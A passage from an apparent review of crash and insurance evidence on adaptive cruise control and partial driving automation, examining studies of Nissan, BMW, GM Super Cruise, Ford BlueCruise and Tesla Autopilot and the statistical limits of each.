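Drivers may lose some of this benefit by going faster. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, studied 40 people from the Boston area who each borrowed a car for about four weeks, either a Range Rover Evoque with ACC or a Volvo S90 with ACC and Pilot Assist. In free-flowing traffic, drivers had an estimated 77 percent probability of speeding when driving manually, 95 percent with ACC, and 96 percent with ACC and lane centring together.

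Most of these people were therefore speeding anyway, and the systems didn't make them go much faster. Monfort and colleagues report that speeders averaged 6.1 mph over the limit in manual driving, 7.0 with ACC and 7.1 with lane centring added. The difference was largest where the limit was 55 mph. The increase may be partly due to the buttons, which in both cars let drivers raise the set speed in steps of 5 mph.

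IIHS calculated that an increase of about 1 mph raises the risk of a fatal crash by roughly 10 percent. The researchers used a standard formula relating speed to crash outcomes and didn't study any crashes. The estimate leaves out any benefit of ACC's longer gaps and earlier braking, so it covers only the added risk from higher speed.

The effect on speeding may also depend on how long people have had the system. In the Virginia Tech research, drivers who borrowed cars sped more often with both systems on, but owners sped less often. The Boston drivers also borrowed their cars, so their speeding may partly reflect how people use a new feature in someone else's car.

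The most negative estimate for ACC comes from the Netherlands. De Winkel's 2024 report for the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, *Veiligheidseffecten van geavanceerde rijhulpsystemen (ADAS)* ("Safety effects of advanced driver assistance systems"), collected published differences in crash rates between vehicles with and without each system. A related journal article, which eDriving, a driver safety company, identifies as *Rethinking Advanced Driver Assistance System taxonomies*, presents the results by type of system. According to its abstract, quoted in The Autopian's *Yet Another Study Shows That Driver Assist Systems May Be Doing More*, crash rates were 8 percent higher with ACC and 12 percent higher with ordinary cruise control, but 10.7 percent lower with AEB.

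Inattention, to which The Autopian attributes the 8 percent difference in crash rates, is unlikely to explain all of it. If ACC were on for a tenth of the driving, weighted by risk, it would have to raise the crash rate by 80 percent while on to produce that difference. The journal article mentions inattention as a possible cause, noting that the international standard for ACC doesn't require it to detect stationary or slow-moving objects and that drivers may trust it too much.

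People who want cruise control may drive further than others. If so, any studies in the review that counted crashes per car instead of per mile would make both kinds of cruise control look dangerous. The review also reports a larger benefit for lane keeping assistance than for AEB (19.1 percent). The American police data show the reverse, which suggests that the studies in the review counted different sorts of crashes. These figures give reason to doubt that ACC prevents many crashes, but they are weak evidence that it causes them.

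### Insurance claims

In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) compared insurance claims for cars with different combinations of these systems. Its most relevant figures are for property damage liability, which pays when an insured driver damages someone else's vehicle or other property. Hitting the car ahead usually leads to such a claim. Collision coverage, which pays for damage to the driver's own car, covers a wider range of accidents.

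In a study of Nissan Rogues, a small SUV, from model years 2017 to 2019, Cicchino found that property damage claims were 8 percent lower for those with automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning than for those with neither. There was no further reduction for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control or the full ProPILOT Assist system.

The results for BMW and Mini cars from model years 2013 to 2017 look more favourable to ACC. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compared cars with each of four packages to cars that had none of them. The figures adjust for the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, the model year and how built-up the area was, and the ranges are 95 percent intervals:

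| Systems on the car | Property damage claims | Collision claims |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane departure warnings | +2.7% (−4.7 to +10.7%) | +1.2% (−3.5 to +6.1%) |
| Warnings and AEB | −12.8% (−15.8 to −9.6%) | −7.0% (−8.9 to −5.1%) |
| Warnings, AEB and ACC | −24.7% (−34.8 to −13.0%) | −6.7% (−13.6 to +0.7%) |
| Warnings, AEB, ACC and lane centring | −25.0% (−28.8 to −21.0%) | −8.6% (−11.2 to −5.9%) |

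Adding ACC appears to double the reduction in property damage claims. But BMWs with ACC also had a better version of AEB. Cicchino found that AEB on some models without ACC worked only up to 35 mph, while on cars with ACC it worked at all speeds. HLDI says the simpler version used a camera and Cicchino says it used radar, but they agree that the better version used both and could brake at highway speeds.

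A driver who bought the ACC package and never switched ACC on would still have had the better AEB. The additional reduction could therefore come from the better AEB, ACC or both, and the claims data can't separate their effects. Since AEB is on nearly all the time and ACC is not, the better AEB could easily account for most of the reduction.

The last two rows are a fairer test of lane centring because both groups had ACC and the better AEB, although the cars with lane centring also had an alert for crossing traffic. The two groups' property damage claims were almost identical. But the comparison is imprecise because cars with ACC but no lane centring made up less than 1 percent of the data. By a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent, lane centring could have reduced these claims by about 15 percent or increased them by about 16 percent.

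These data don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so even a large effect on motorways might not have been visible. Many claims come from minor bumps in car parks and slow traffic, where drivers would seldom use lane centring.

### Rogues on motorways and slow roads

With police reports, researchers can look only at the crashes that partial driving automation might prevent. Cicchino used reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022 to study the same Nissan and BMW models. She identified crashes on limited-access roads (interstates, freeways and expressways, the American equivalents of motorways) and on other roads with speed limits of 35 mph or lower. She estimated how far the cars had been driven using HLDI's mileage figures, which are based on odometer readings from services and inspections.

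Rogues hit the vehicle ahead this often:

| Systems on the car | Motorway crashes | Per 100 million miles | Slow-road crashes | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 525 | 15.9 | 597 | 18.1 |
| AEB | 422 | 11.7 | 432 | 12.0 |
| AEB and ACC | 107 | 10.7 | 121 | 12.1 |
| AEB and ProPILOT | 73 | 8.9 | 54 | 6.6 |

The mileage figures cover all of a car's driving, because odometers don't record the type of road. After adjusting for state, model year and the driver's age and sex, Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT had a motorway crash rate 0.74 times that of Rogues with AEB alone (interval 0.55 to 1.00). For ACC without lane centring, the rate ratio was 0.90 (interval 0.69 to 1.18).

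Something other than ProPILOT must have made these Rogues less likely to crash, because their advantage was larger on slow roads, where drivers rarely use ProPILOT. The ratio there was 0.57, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.80. If ProPILOT prevented about a quarter of the rear-end crashes that AEB doesn't, as the ratio of 0.74 would suggest on its own, the advantage should have mostly disappeared on those roads.

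ACC works at low speeds, and lane centring works below 37 mph when the car is following another vehicle, so some drivers may have used ProPILOT on slow roads. But by the dilution formula, even a system that prevented every rear-end crash while it was on would have to be on for 43 percent of slow-road driving to produce a ratio of 0.57. That much use is implausible, because even on motorways, drivers in a field trial that Cicchino describes had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for an average of only 8 to 20 percent of their miles, depending on the version.

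Even without the slow-road check, the Volvo figures suggest that the motorway result probably overstates the effect of ProPILOT. A perfect system would have to be on for 26 percent of motorway driving to produce a ratio of 0.74, and ProPILOT is not perfect, so it would need to be on for more than that. Some people do use these systems that much, since individual Volvo drivers ranged from 0.2 to 65 percent.

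A press release on the study (IIHS, 2024) reports a larger reduction, with rear-end crash rates 62 percent lower for Rogues with ProPILOT than for Rogues without any crash avoidance systems. Most of that reduction is due to AEB. The comparison is also indirect because it compares 2017 Rogues with later ones. AEB became standard on the 2018 Rogue, and ProPILOT was available only from that year. The comparison with AEB alone is better because it can use cars of the same model year.

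### Does the slow-road check rule out a benefit?

The slow-road check shows that ProPILOT doesn't account for all of the difference, but it doesn't rule out some effect. If ProPILOT owners do more of their driving on motorways than other Rogue owners, the mileage data will make their motorway crash rate look too high and their slow-road rate too low. Cicchino mentions this problem but writes, apparently by mistake, that it would "underestimate" the effect on both kinds of road.

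To see how much this matters, let *m* be the share of ProPILOT owners' miles that are on motorways divided by the same share for owners of Rogues with AEB alone, and let *s* be the equivalent ratio for slow roads. Suppose ProPILOT multiplies motorway crashes by *r* and has no effect on slow roads. If its owners are more careful drivers, and equally so on both kinds of road, their carefulness cancels out when the two rate ratios are divided:

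$$\frac{0.74}{0.57} \approx 1.3 = r \times \frac{m}{s}.$$

If both groups used the same mixture of roads, *r* would be 1.3, meaning that ProPILOT increased motorway rear-end crashes by 30 percent. But suppose ProPILOT owners did 40 percent of their driving on motorways and 25 percent on slow roads, while the other owners did 30 percent on each. Then *m*/*s* would be 1.6, and *r* would be about 0.8, a reduction of about a fifth. People who drive a lot on motorways may well be keener to pay for ProPILOT.

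The estimate of 1.3 is also uncertain because Rogues with ProPILOT had only 73 motorway crashes and 54 slow-road crashes. By a rough calculation, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.0, so these data are compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a substantial harm.

The same method does detect the benefit of AEB. Rogues with AEB alone had 49 percent fewer motorway rear-end crashes than those without it, which Cicchino notes is close to earlier estimates for all roads. However, there is little dilution in the estimate for AEB.

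### Lane departures and headlights

Lane centring should help most when a car would otherwise drift out of its lane. To study this, Cicchino counted single-vehicle crashes in which a car left the road, crossed the centre, overturned or hit a fixed object. She also counted sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. She excluded drivers who were changing lanes, turning or merging, so most of the remaining crashes involved accidental lane departures.

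The pattern for Rogues was similar for lane departure crashes and rear-end crashes. On motorways, Rogues with ProPILOT had 0.75 times as many lane departure crashes per mile as Rogues with lane keeping assistance alone (interval 0.56 to 1.00). On slow roads, the ratio was 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93), even though neither system could have prevented many departures there. Below 37 mph, the Rogue's lane keeping assistance doesn't work, and its lane centring works only when there is a vehicle to follow.

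Drivers also had to turn the Rogue's lane keeping assistance on again for every trip, which made it less useful. This may help explain why Rogues with lane keeping alone did not have significantly fewer lane departure crashes than those without it.

Better headlights could explain some of ProPILOT's apparent advantage. On motorways in the dark, Rogues with ProPILOT had 0.57 times as many lane departure crashes as those with lane keeping alone (interval 0.35 to 0.94). In daylight, the two rates were much closer, at 5.9 and 6.7 per 100 million miles before adjustment. IIHS rated some Rogues' headlights "poor" and others "acceptable". The police and insurance data didn't include each car's headlight type, but according to IIHS, Cicchino learned from Nissan's marketing materials that cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones.

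This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Other IIHS research suggests that acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent compared with poor ones. Even if every Rogue with ProPILOT had the better headlights and no other Rogue did, headlights would explain a ratio of only 0.85. Dividing 0.57 by 0.85 leaves a ratio of 0.67. The difference between day and night could also be chance, since Rogues with ProPILOT had only 21 of these crashes in the dark.

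Headlights are even less likely to explain the rear-end crashes, because the vehicle ahead has tail lights. People who paid extra for ProPILOT probably also differed from other owners in how carefully they drove or where they went. The check on slow roads can reveal such differences.

(Readers of the IIHS press release will find a larger lane departure result, 44 percent fewer crashes for Rogues with ProPILOT than for Rogues with neither it nor lane keeping. Cicchino's own rate ratio of 0.66 implies 34 percent.)

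### No clear effect in BMWs

For BMW and Mini cars, Cicchino studied only lane departure crashes, because the different versions of AEB made the rear-end crashes impossible to interpret. On motorways, cars with BMW's partial driving automation, Driving Assistant Plus, had 0.89 times as many lane departure crashes per mile as cars with lane keeping assistance alone (interval 0.68 to 1.17), which was not a significant difference. The differences on slow roads, and on motorways in daylight and in darkness, were not significant either.

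This result is easier to interpret than Nissan's because it doesn't include an implausible benefit on slow roads, but it still doesn't show what happens while the system is on. The estimate is based on 72 crashes among cars with Driving Assistant Plus, and no one knows how much their drivers used it. If they had it on for a fifth of their motorway driving, a system that halved lane departures while on would produce a ratio of 0.90, almost exactly what Cicchino found. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is also well within the interval.

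The interval doesn't exclude harm either. With the same amount of use, its upper end of 1.17 would mean that Driving Assistant Plus increased lane departure crashes by 85 percent while it was on.

Both carmakers' systems were early designs that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Newer versions may steer better and monitor drivers more closely, and some systems now allow hands-free driving. The Nissan and BMW results are therefore only a rough guide to how newer systems affect crashes.

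### The most it could prevent

Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Cicchino reports that in 2021, 26 percent of the miles driven in the United States were on interstates, but only 10 percent of crashes happened there. Rear-end crashes and accidental lane departures on interstates made up 6 percent of all police-reported crashes. If drivers used partial driving automation for a share *u* of interstate driving, and it prevented a share *e* of these crashes while it was on, the reduction in all crashes would be

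$$0.06 \times u \times e.$$

If the system were on half the time and prevented every relevant crash, this would be 3 percent. With 20 percent use, the top of the Volvo range, and half of the relevant crashes prevented, it would be 0.6 percent. AEB and lane keeping assistance already prevent some of the same crashes, so the added benefit would be even smaller.

The insurance studies therefore had little chance of finding an effect. HLDI's comparison of BMWs with and without lane centring could not have distinguished a 3 percent reduction from no change. Insurance data also include more minor incidents than police data, so the largest possible effect on claims is even smaller than 3 percent.

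The ceiling might be too low for two reasons. The Nissan and BMW systems also worked on roads other than interstates, so they could prevent some crashes that the 6 percent leaves out. Interstate crashes are also more often deadly than crashes elsewhere, accounting for 17 percent of crash deaths by the estimate that Mueller cites. If the relevant crash types made up the same share of fatal interstate crashes as of all interstate crashes, a perfect system in use half the time would prevent about 5 percent of crash deaths.

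The ceiling also applies only to the benefit. A system can at most prevent all of the relevant crashes, but there is no similar limit on how much it could raise a driver's crash rate if she stopped paying attention. A ceiling for the whole country is a poor guide for an individual driver, because someone who drives mostly on motorways could benefit more than average from a good system, or be at greater risk from a bad one.

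As of July 2024, IIHS holds that partial driving automation is not a safety technology. Its president, David Harkey, called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Cicchino argues more cautiously that people should treat it as a convenience unless strong evidence of a safety benefit appears.

This is sensible advice to buyers and regulators, because a carmaker that advertises a safety benefit should have evidence for it. But the data don't justify the comparison with heated seats. Unlike heated seats, partial automation steers the car and might lead drivers to stop watching the road. The Nissan and BMW studies found no convincing benefit from it beyond that of AEB and lane keeping assistance, and no significant increase in crashes or claims, but they were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

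Cicchino recommends keeping automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance on whenever partial driving automation is on, because their benefits are better established. She also argues that future studies need to measure when drivers use these systems, for example with telematics data, which cars transmit while being driven.

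## General Motors' Super Cruise: use, braking events and crashes

GM has the kind of telematics data that Cicchino asked for, including records of when Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system, switches on and off. Researchers at the University of Michigan have used these data to study how owners drive with Super Cruise and whether it was on when they crashed.

### How Super Cruise works

GM introduced Super Cruise, which combines ACC with lane centring, on the 2018 Cadillac CT6. Unlike Autopilot, it works only on roads that GM has mapped in detail. These were originally about 130,000 miles of motorway, but GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) says they now include some secondary roads.

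Super Cruise lets the driver take her hands off the wheel, but she has to keep watching the road, and a camera tracks her face. If she looks away for too long, a light bar on the steering wheel flashes green. If she doesn't look back, it flashes red and she has to take over the steering. If she ignores that, she can't use Super Cruise again until she next starts the car, and the car eventually stops in its lane. The car also alerts her to take over when it reaches one of its limits, for instance when it can no longer detect the lane markings.

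### How owners use it

*Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, followed 2,642 CT6s with Super Cruise for 14 months from February 2020, along with 1,196 CT6s that had ACC but not Super Cruise. NHTSA paid for part of the work, and two of the seven authors worked for GM. The data included no video or information about who was driving.

Drivers never turned on Super Cruise in 28 percent of the equipped cars, excluding cars that covered less than 100 miles or never went on a motorway. Across the fleet, it was on for 18 percent of motorway miles, or 1.7 million miles. Among cars in which drivers used it, 14 percent had it on for over half of their motorway driving.

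Drivers preferred to use Super Cruise when driving was easy. *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation* (LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides from the same project, reports that the odds of being in free-flowing traffic were 6.9 times as high with Super Cruise as in manual driving. Drivers also used it more on straight roads, in dry weather, outside cities and at night. Traffic is lighter at night, but darkness can make it harder for a car's sensors to recognise a hazard.

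Half of all periods of use lasted less than 2.6 minutes. Drivers overrode the system by steering in 57 percent of all periods, often to change lanes, and were reminded to watch the road in 47 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 57 percent for the reminders too, apparently by mistake.) The car requested a takeover about once every nine minutes. Drivers with this much to do may stay alert for the same reason that MIT's Autopilot drivers apparently did. But the typical gap between periods of use on the same trip was only 49 seconds, so many short periods could add up to a long spell of supervision.

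Ninety-one percent of the reminders ended without a further alert, but about a third of the cars that used Super Cruise had at least one lockout.

Owners did not speed more with Super Cruise on, unlike the Boston drivers who borrowed cars with ACC. In free-flowing traffic, their median speed was about the same as in manual driving and their top speed was about 1 mph lower.

### Fewer hard-braking events

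LeBlanc and colleagues counted how often a car slowed by more than 2.6 metres per second each second. This is firm braking but not necessarily an emergency, since a car slowing at that rate from 65 miles per hour would take 11 seconds to stop.

The study matched drives with Super Cruise on to drives by the same car over the same stretch of road, at a similar time of day, with Super Cruise off and the driver either driving manually or using ACC. After adjusting for traffic, the odds of a hard-braking event were 0.58 times as high with Super Cruise on as with it off (interval 0.44 to 0.76).

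A second study, *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in 5,829 cars from model year 2021. With Super Cruise, hard braking was 37 percent less frequent in typical traffic and 22 percent less frequent where traffic flowed freely only half the time.

Most of this reduction may come from the automated speed control. In CT6s without Super Cruise, the odds of hard braking with adaptive cruise control on were 0.60 times those in manual driving. Adding lane centring and hands-free driving may therefore make little difference to hard braking, although the two comparisons used different cars.

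Some of the reduction may also be due to how the researchers counted events. Braking switches Super Cruise off, and the matched comparison used only stretches when it stayed on. If a driver saw stopped traffic and braked hard, that event might not count against Super Cruise. According to the 2022 slides, this analysis leaves out braking after a period of use ends.

LeBlanc and colleagues looked separately at the five seconds after Super Cruise switched off. When the car had requested a takeover for a reason other than inattention, and the driver wasn't leaving the motorway, hard braking was 2.2 times as common as in matched driving, after adjusting for how often the cars slowed gently. The researchers couldn't tell whether the driver or the car was braking. Super Cruise might therefore prevent some hard braking but only postpone some until the driver takes over.

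Even a real reduction in hard braking would not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Suppose dangerous situations arise *h* times per million miles, and the driver and car together fail to respond to a share *f* of them. If every response involves hard braking and every failure ends in a crash, then

$$\text{hard braking} = h(1-f), \qquad \text{crashes} = hf.$$

If Super Cruise reduced dangerous situations by 40 percent but raised the share that end in a crash from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, hard braking would fall by 40 percent and crashes would rise by 80 percent. When a driver hits a stopped car without braking, no hard-braking event is recorded. The reduction in hard braking is still mildly encouraging, because cars that keep a longer gap should get into fewer dangerous situations, but it can't show how well drivers handle the ones that remain.

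Neither study recorded an automatic crash notification, which a car sends after a serious impact, in the 4.5 million miles driven with Super Cruise on. But the first study also recorded none on the same roads with Super Cruise off, over what must have been roughly 8 million miles, so their absence doesn't show that Super Cruise is safer than manual driving.

### One crash out of eight

*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) looked for effects on actual crashes. GM funded the study, employed three of its five authors, and used its own records to determine whether Super Cruise had been on.

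The study began with 2,351 police-reported crashes in 12 states involving Cadillacs with Super Cruise or similar Cadillacs without it. All of these Cadillacs had AEB and lane keeping assistance. Only 276 of the crashes were on roads where Super Cruise works and of a type the study could use, and 18 of those involved a car with Super Cruise. In 11 of the 18, that car hit a vehicle ahead, sideswiped one going the same way or left the road. GM had no record of a trip at the reported time for three of the 11, which left eight.

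Super Cruise was on at or around the time of only one of the eight crashes, in which the Cadillac hit the vehicle ahead. The system had stopped working normally somewhere near the crash site, and Leslie and colleagues could not determine whether it contributed to the crash.

One in eight is 12.5 percent, which is less than the 18 percent of motorway miles driven with Super Cruise on. However, eight crashes are far too few for this to mean much. If Super Cruise is on for a share *u* of the driving and multiplies the crash rate by *r*, the expected share of crashes with it on is

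$$p = \frac{ur}{1-u+ur}.$$

If the crashes are independent, the chance that it was on in no more than one of eight is

$$(1-p)^8 + 8p(1-p)^7.$$

With *u* at 18 percent, this gives:

| Effect of Super Cruise while on | Expected share of crashes with it on | Chance of one or none in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the crash rate | 10% | 82% |
| No effect | 18% | 56% |
| Doubles the crash rate | 31% | 25% |

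A system that doubled the crash rate would therefore have a one-in-four chance of producing a result at least this good. An exact 95 percent interval for *r* extends from almost zero to about 5. Even if the system had been off in all eight crashes, the result would have been inconclusive, because a system with no effect would have a 20 percent chance of producing it.

The comparison with 18 percent is also slightly too favourable to Super Cruise. Drivers use it in easy conditions, so it should be on in less than 18 percent of crashes even if it has no effect.

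### Cadillacs with and without Super Cruise

Two further tests compared cars with and without Super Cruise, regardless of whether it was on. In the first, Leslie and colleagues estimated that CT6s with Super Cruise made up 34 percent of the CT6 fleet, weighted by how long the cars had been on the road. These cars were involved in 7 of the 12 CT6 sideswipes, 1 of the 7 road departures and 2 of the 4 rear-end crashes. None of these shares differed significantly from 34 percent. The Escalade, a large SUV, added almost no data because only one with Super Cruise had a relevant crash.

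The other test used quasi-induced exposure, comparing sideswipes with control crashes. The estimated odds of a sideswipe were 1.6 to 1.9 times as high for cars with Super Cruise when the controls were crashes in which another vehicle hit the Cadillac from behind. The ratio fell to 1.07 when the controls were sideswipes on roads where Super Cruise doesn't work. Cars with Super Cruise apparently had more sideswipes everywhere, so the system is unlikely to be the reason.

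All three versions of the test gave odds of a rear-end crash about 40 percent lower with Super Cruise. Their agreement adds little evidence because all three relied on the same two crashes by equipped cars. The intervals were also wide, with odds ratios from about 0.1 to 3. In the simpler test, those two crashes were more than expected.

The shortage of crashes limits statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Leslie and colleagues calculated how many crashes a simple comparison of equipped and unequipped cars would need for 80 percent power. If Super Cruise prevented a fifth of relevant crashes while on, drivers used it for a fifth of their miles, and a quarter of the cars had it, the study would need 14,542 crashes, mainly because the system would prevent only 4 percent of the equipped cars' relevant crashes overall. If half the cars had Super Cruise and drivers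 never turned it off, 201 crashes would be enough, but the largest group in their own comparison had 73.

They accordingly warned that their results are "not a definitive conclusion of 'no effect'". The results are just as compatible with substantial harm.

### GM's 700 million miles

GM has since made the much stronger claim that customers had driven over 700 million miles hands-free with no crashes attributed to Super Cruise, according to *GM Reports Strong Adoption and Zero Crashes for Super Cruise* (Anochie, 2025).

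A distance of 700 million miles would be informative if GM had counted all crashes. At the average rate in the 2022 slides, 0.2 police-reported crashes per 100,000 miles, about 1,400 crashes would be expected. Motorways are safer than average, with interstates accounting for 26 percent of the miles and 10 percent of the crashes in Cicchino's figures, which reduces the expected number to about 540. If Super Cruise prevented nine-tenths of them, more than 50 would remain. It is therefore very unlikely that no one crashed while using it, and the claim depends on what GM means by "attributed".

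GM's explanation, according to Anochie, is that no one found the system to be at fault. But Super Cruise leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. If a driver looks at her phone and hits a stopped car that Super Cruise failed to detect, GM could attribute the crash to her, even though the debate is about whether such crashes become more common. The one crash in the Michigan study with Super Cruise on would presumably not count either, because Super Cruise's role in it was unclear.

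Outsiders can also find it hard to establish whether a system was on. Autoblog's *Hands-Free Driving Is Surging* describes a crash in Ohio in May 2025 in which a Ford pickup hit a guardrail and rolled over. A passenger says BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, failed to disengage, but Ford says its data show that BlueCruise had been off for at least 20 seconds.

GM could settle much of this by publishing every police-reported crash on its mapped roads, regardless of fault, and whether Super Cruise was on. Assuming 18 percent use, roughly 150 relevant crashes in which this is known would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if Super Cruise halves the crash rate. The 2022 study had eight such crashes, but GM now has nearly 750,000 vehicles with the system and has passed a billion miles. GM announced that mileage in August 2026 without making any claim about crashes.

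### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise, like Super Cruise, allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways and monitors the driver with a camera. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports findings on two night-time crashes in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total.

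In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate. In Philadelphia, a Ford doing 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit hit one of two stopped cars and pushed it into the other. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the Ford's automation braked or steered away. The vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the obstacle each time, as the lead car did in Volvo's test-track experiments.

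BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph its ACC would not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. (Autoblog gives the threshold as 62 mph.) Ford chose this limit because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and unnecessary braking is also dangerous. AEB could respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current AEB to have enough confidence in its detection to brake in conditions like these. The driver was therefore the main safeguard against a stopped car, but the owner's manual did not mention the ACC limit, so she may not have known this.

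Super Cruise's camera was meant to ensure that drivers watched the road. It gave an alert after a driver looked away continuously for five seconds, long enough to travel about 550 feet at 75 mph. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver who repeatedly looked away for four and a half seconds and back for half a second would get no alert, even though their eyes were off the road 90 percent of the time.

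The San Antonio driver spent very little time looking at the road and repeatedly looked away, probably at the navigation display. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, an article on the site CarComplaints, reports that the driver received two alerts in the 30 seconds before impact. The article doesn't explain why the alerts failed to help, but a driver can respond to an alert with a glance at the road and then look away again.

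The Philadelphia driver was drunk and probably using her phone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or looking at a phone held in front of it, and Ford had not designed the camera to detect impairment.

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It also found that the San Antonio car's inability to detect the Honda had contributed to that crash. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports Ford's response that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The NTSB's findings and Ford's statement can both be true, because the system may have worked as Ford designed it. Ford could therefore leave both crashes out of a record like GM's if it defined "attributed" narrowly enough.

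The San Antonio crash is better evidence than the Philadelphia crash that partial driving automation can cause a crash, because a driver who is steering by hand can't easily look at a navigation display for so long. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and driving far over the speed limit, so she might well have crashed without BlueCruise.

These findings don't show that Super Cruise would have failed in the same way, because the NTSB examined only Ford's alerts and braking software, and GM's are different. But Ford said that systems across the industry have difficulty detecting stationary vehicles at high speed, and GM owners also prefer to use Super Cruise at night. A driver-facing camera is not enough to keep drivers attentive if the system lets them look away most of the time.

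After the investigation, the NTSB recommended tightening those rules. It asked NHTSA to require cameras that add up short glances over a longer period and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds for partial driving automation based on what the whole system can handle. Those limits could mean turning off hands-free driving at speeds where the car won't brake for a stopped vehicle.

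Two fatal crashes are too few to show whether BlueCruise is more dangerous than manual driving. Autoblog reports that Ford's customers drove 264 million miles with it in the United States in 2025, 88 percent more than the year before, which implies about 140 million miles in 2024. If these were the only fatal crashes with BlueCruise on in 2024, there was one every 70 million miles. With only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one every 19 million miles to one every 580 million.

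## Tesla's published crash rates and their corrections

BlueCruise's two fatal crashes are too few to give a useful crash rate. Tesla publishes crash rates based on billions of miles its customers have driven with partial driving automation, so chance is a much smaller problem. Finding a fair comparison for those rates is harder.

### A 40 percent drop in airbag crashes

The best-known figure comes from the government investigation that followed Joshua Brown's death in 2016. NHTSA (2017) reported that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag dropped by "almost 40 percent" after Autosteer, Tesla's lane centring, was installed. The investigation covered 43,781 Teslas with Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with ACC. Many owners had driven their cars for some time before they got Autosteer through a software update.

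NHTSA did not publish the crash counts at first. There were 86 crashes with airbag deployment in 64.8 million miles before installation (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million miles).

According to a footnote, these rates cover all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. The drop is therefore too large for Autosteer to have caused. By the dilution formula, even a system that prevented every crash while it was on would have to be on for 39 percent of driving, weighted by risk, to produce a drop that large. Drivers in MIT's study used Autopilot for 35 percent of their miles, mostly on fast roads, where crashes are less frequent.

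Tesla nevertheless cited the figure after another fatal Autopilot crash in March 2018. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that NHTSA then called its own analysis a "cursory comparison" that had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness.

### Miles that NHTSA didn't count

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm, sued for the data and got them in November 2018. Its *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) explains that NHTSA needed each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed to calculate crash rates before and after installation. Tesla instead supplied the last mileage reading before installation and the next one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing.

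| Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,714 with matching readings | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| 8,881 with a gap between readings | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| 14,260 with no reading before | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| 14,791 with neither reading | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

NHTSA therefore counted 18 crashes before installation in cars for which it had counted no miles before installation. It also left out about 59 million miles driven between the two readings in the second row. Both errors inflate the earlier crash rate more than the later one.

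In a rough calculation that assumes half of the missing 59 million miles came before installation, the first two rows together give 0.72 crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.75 after it, so the drop disappears.

Quality Control Systems Corp. drew more attention to the 5,714 cars with complete data, whose crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had set aside all the other cars, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. The firm replied, in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, that it had accounted for all 43,781 cars. Its analysis of the missing miles did include them all, but the 59 percent figure comes from 13 percent of the cars.

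The rise isn't good evidence of harm either. A rough calculation that accounts only for chance puts the true rise between 4 and 143 percent. The data also leave out crashes that wrecked cars before the update, because those cars never received Autosteer, so the earlier crash rate looks too low. The firm's statistical model implied that driving further made an airbag crash less likely, and the firm doubted that the data were accurate enough.

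Some of the early miles were also driven before Tesla had switched on AEB and forward collision warning in these cars, so even a real drop in the crash rate could have been due to protective automation. The firm cites an HLDI study of the Model S that associated enabling Autopilot with 13 percent fewer collision claims but no significant change in property damage or injury claims.

### Correcting for the road

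Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for its cars in 2018. It counted a crash if an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which it said covered nearly every crash at about 12 mph or more. It attributed a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla published only the average miles between crashes, without the number of crashes or the total distance driven.

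Tesla's reports imply that from mid-2018 to early 2021, its cars crashed 43 percent less often per mile with Autopilot than in manual driving with the active safety features on. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated how much of that difference is due to the types of roads on which each was used.

Suppose a driver crashes at rate *f* per mile on motorways and *k* times as often on other roads. If a share *p* of her miles are on motorways, her overall rate is

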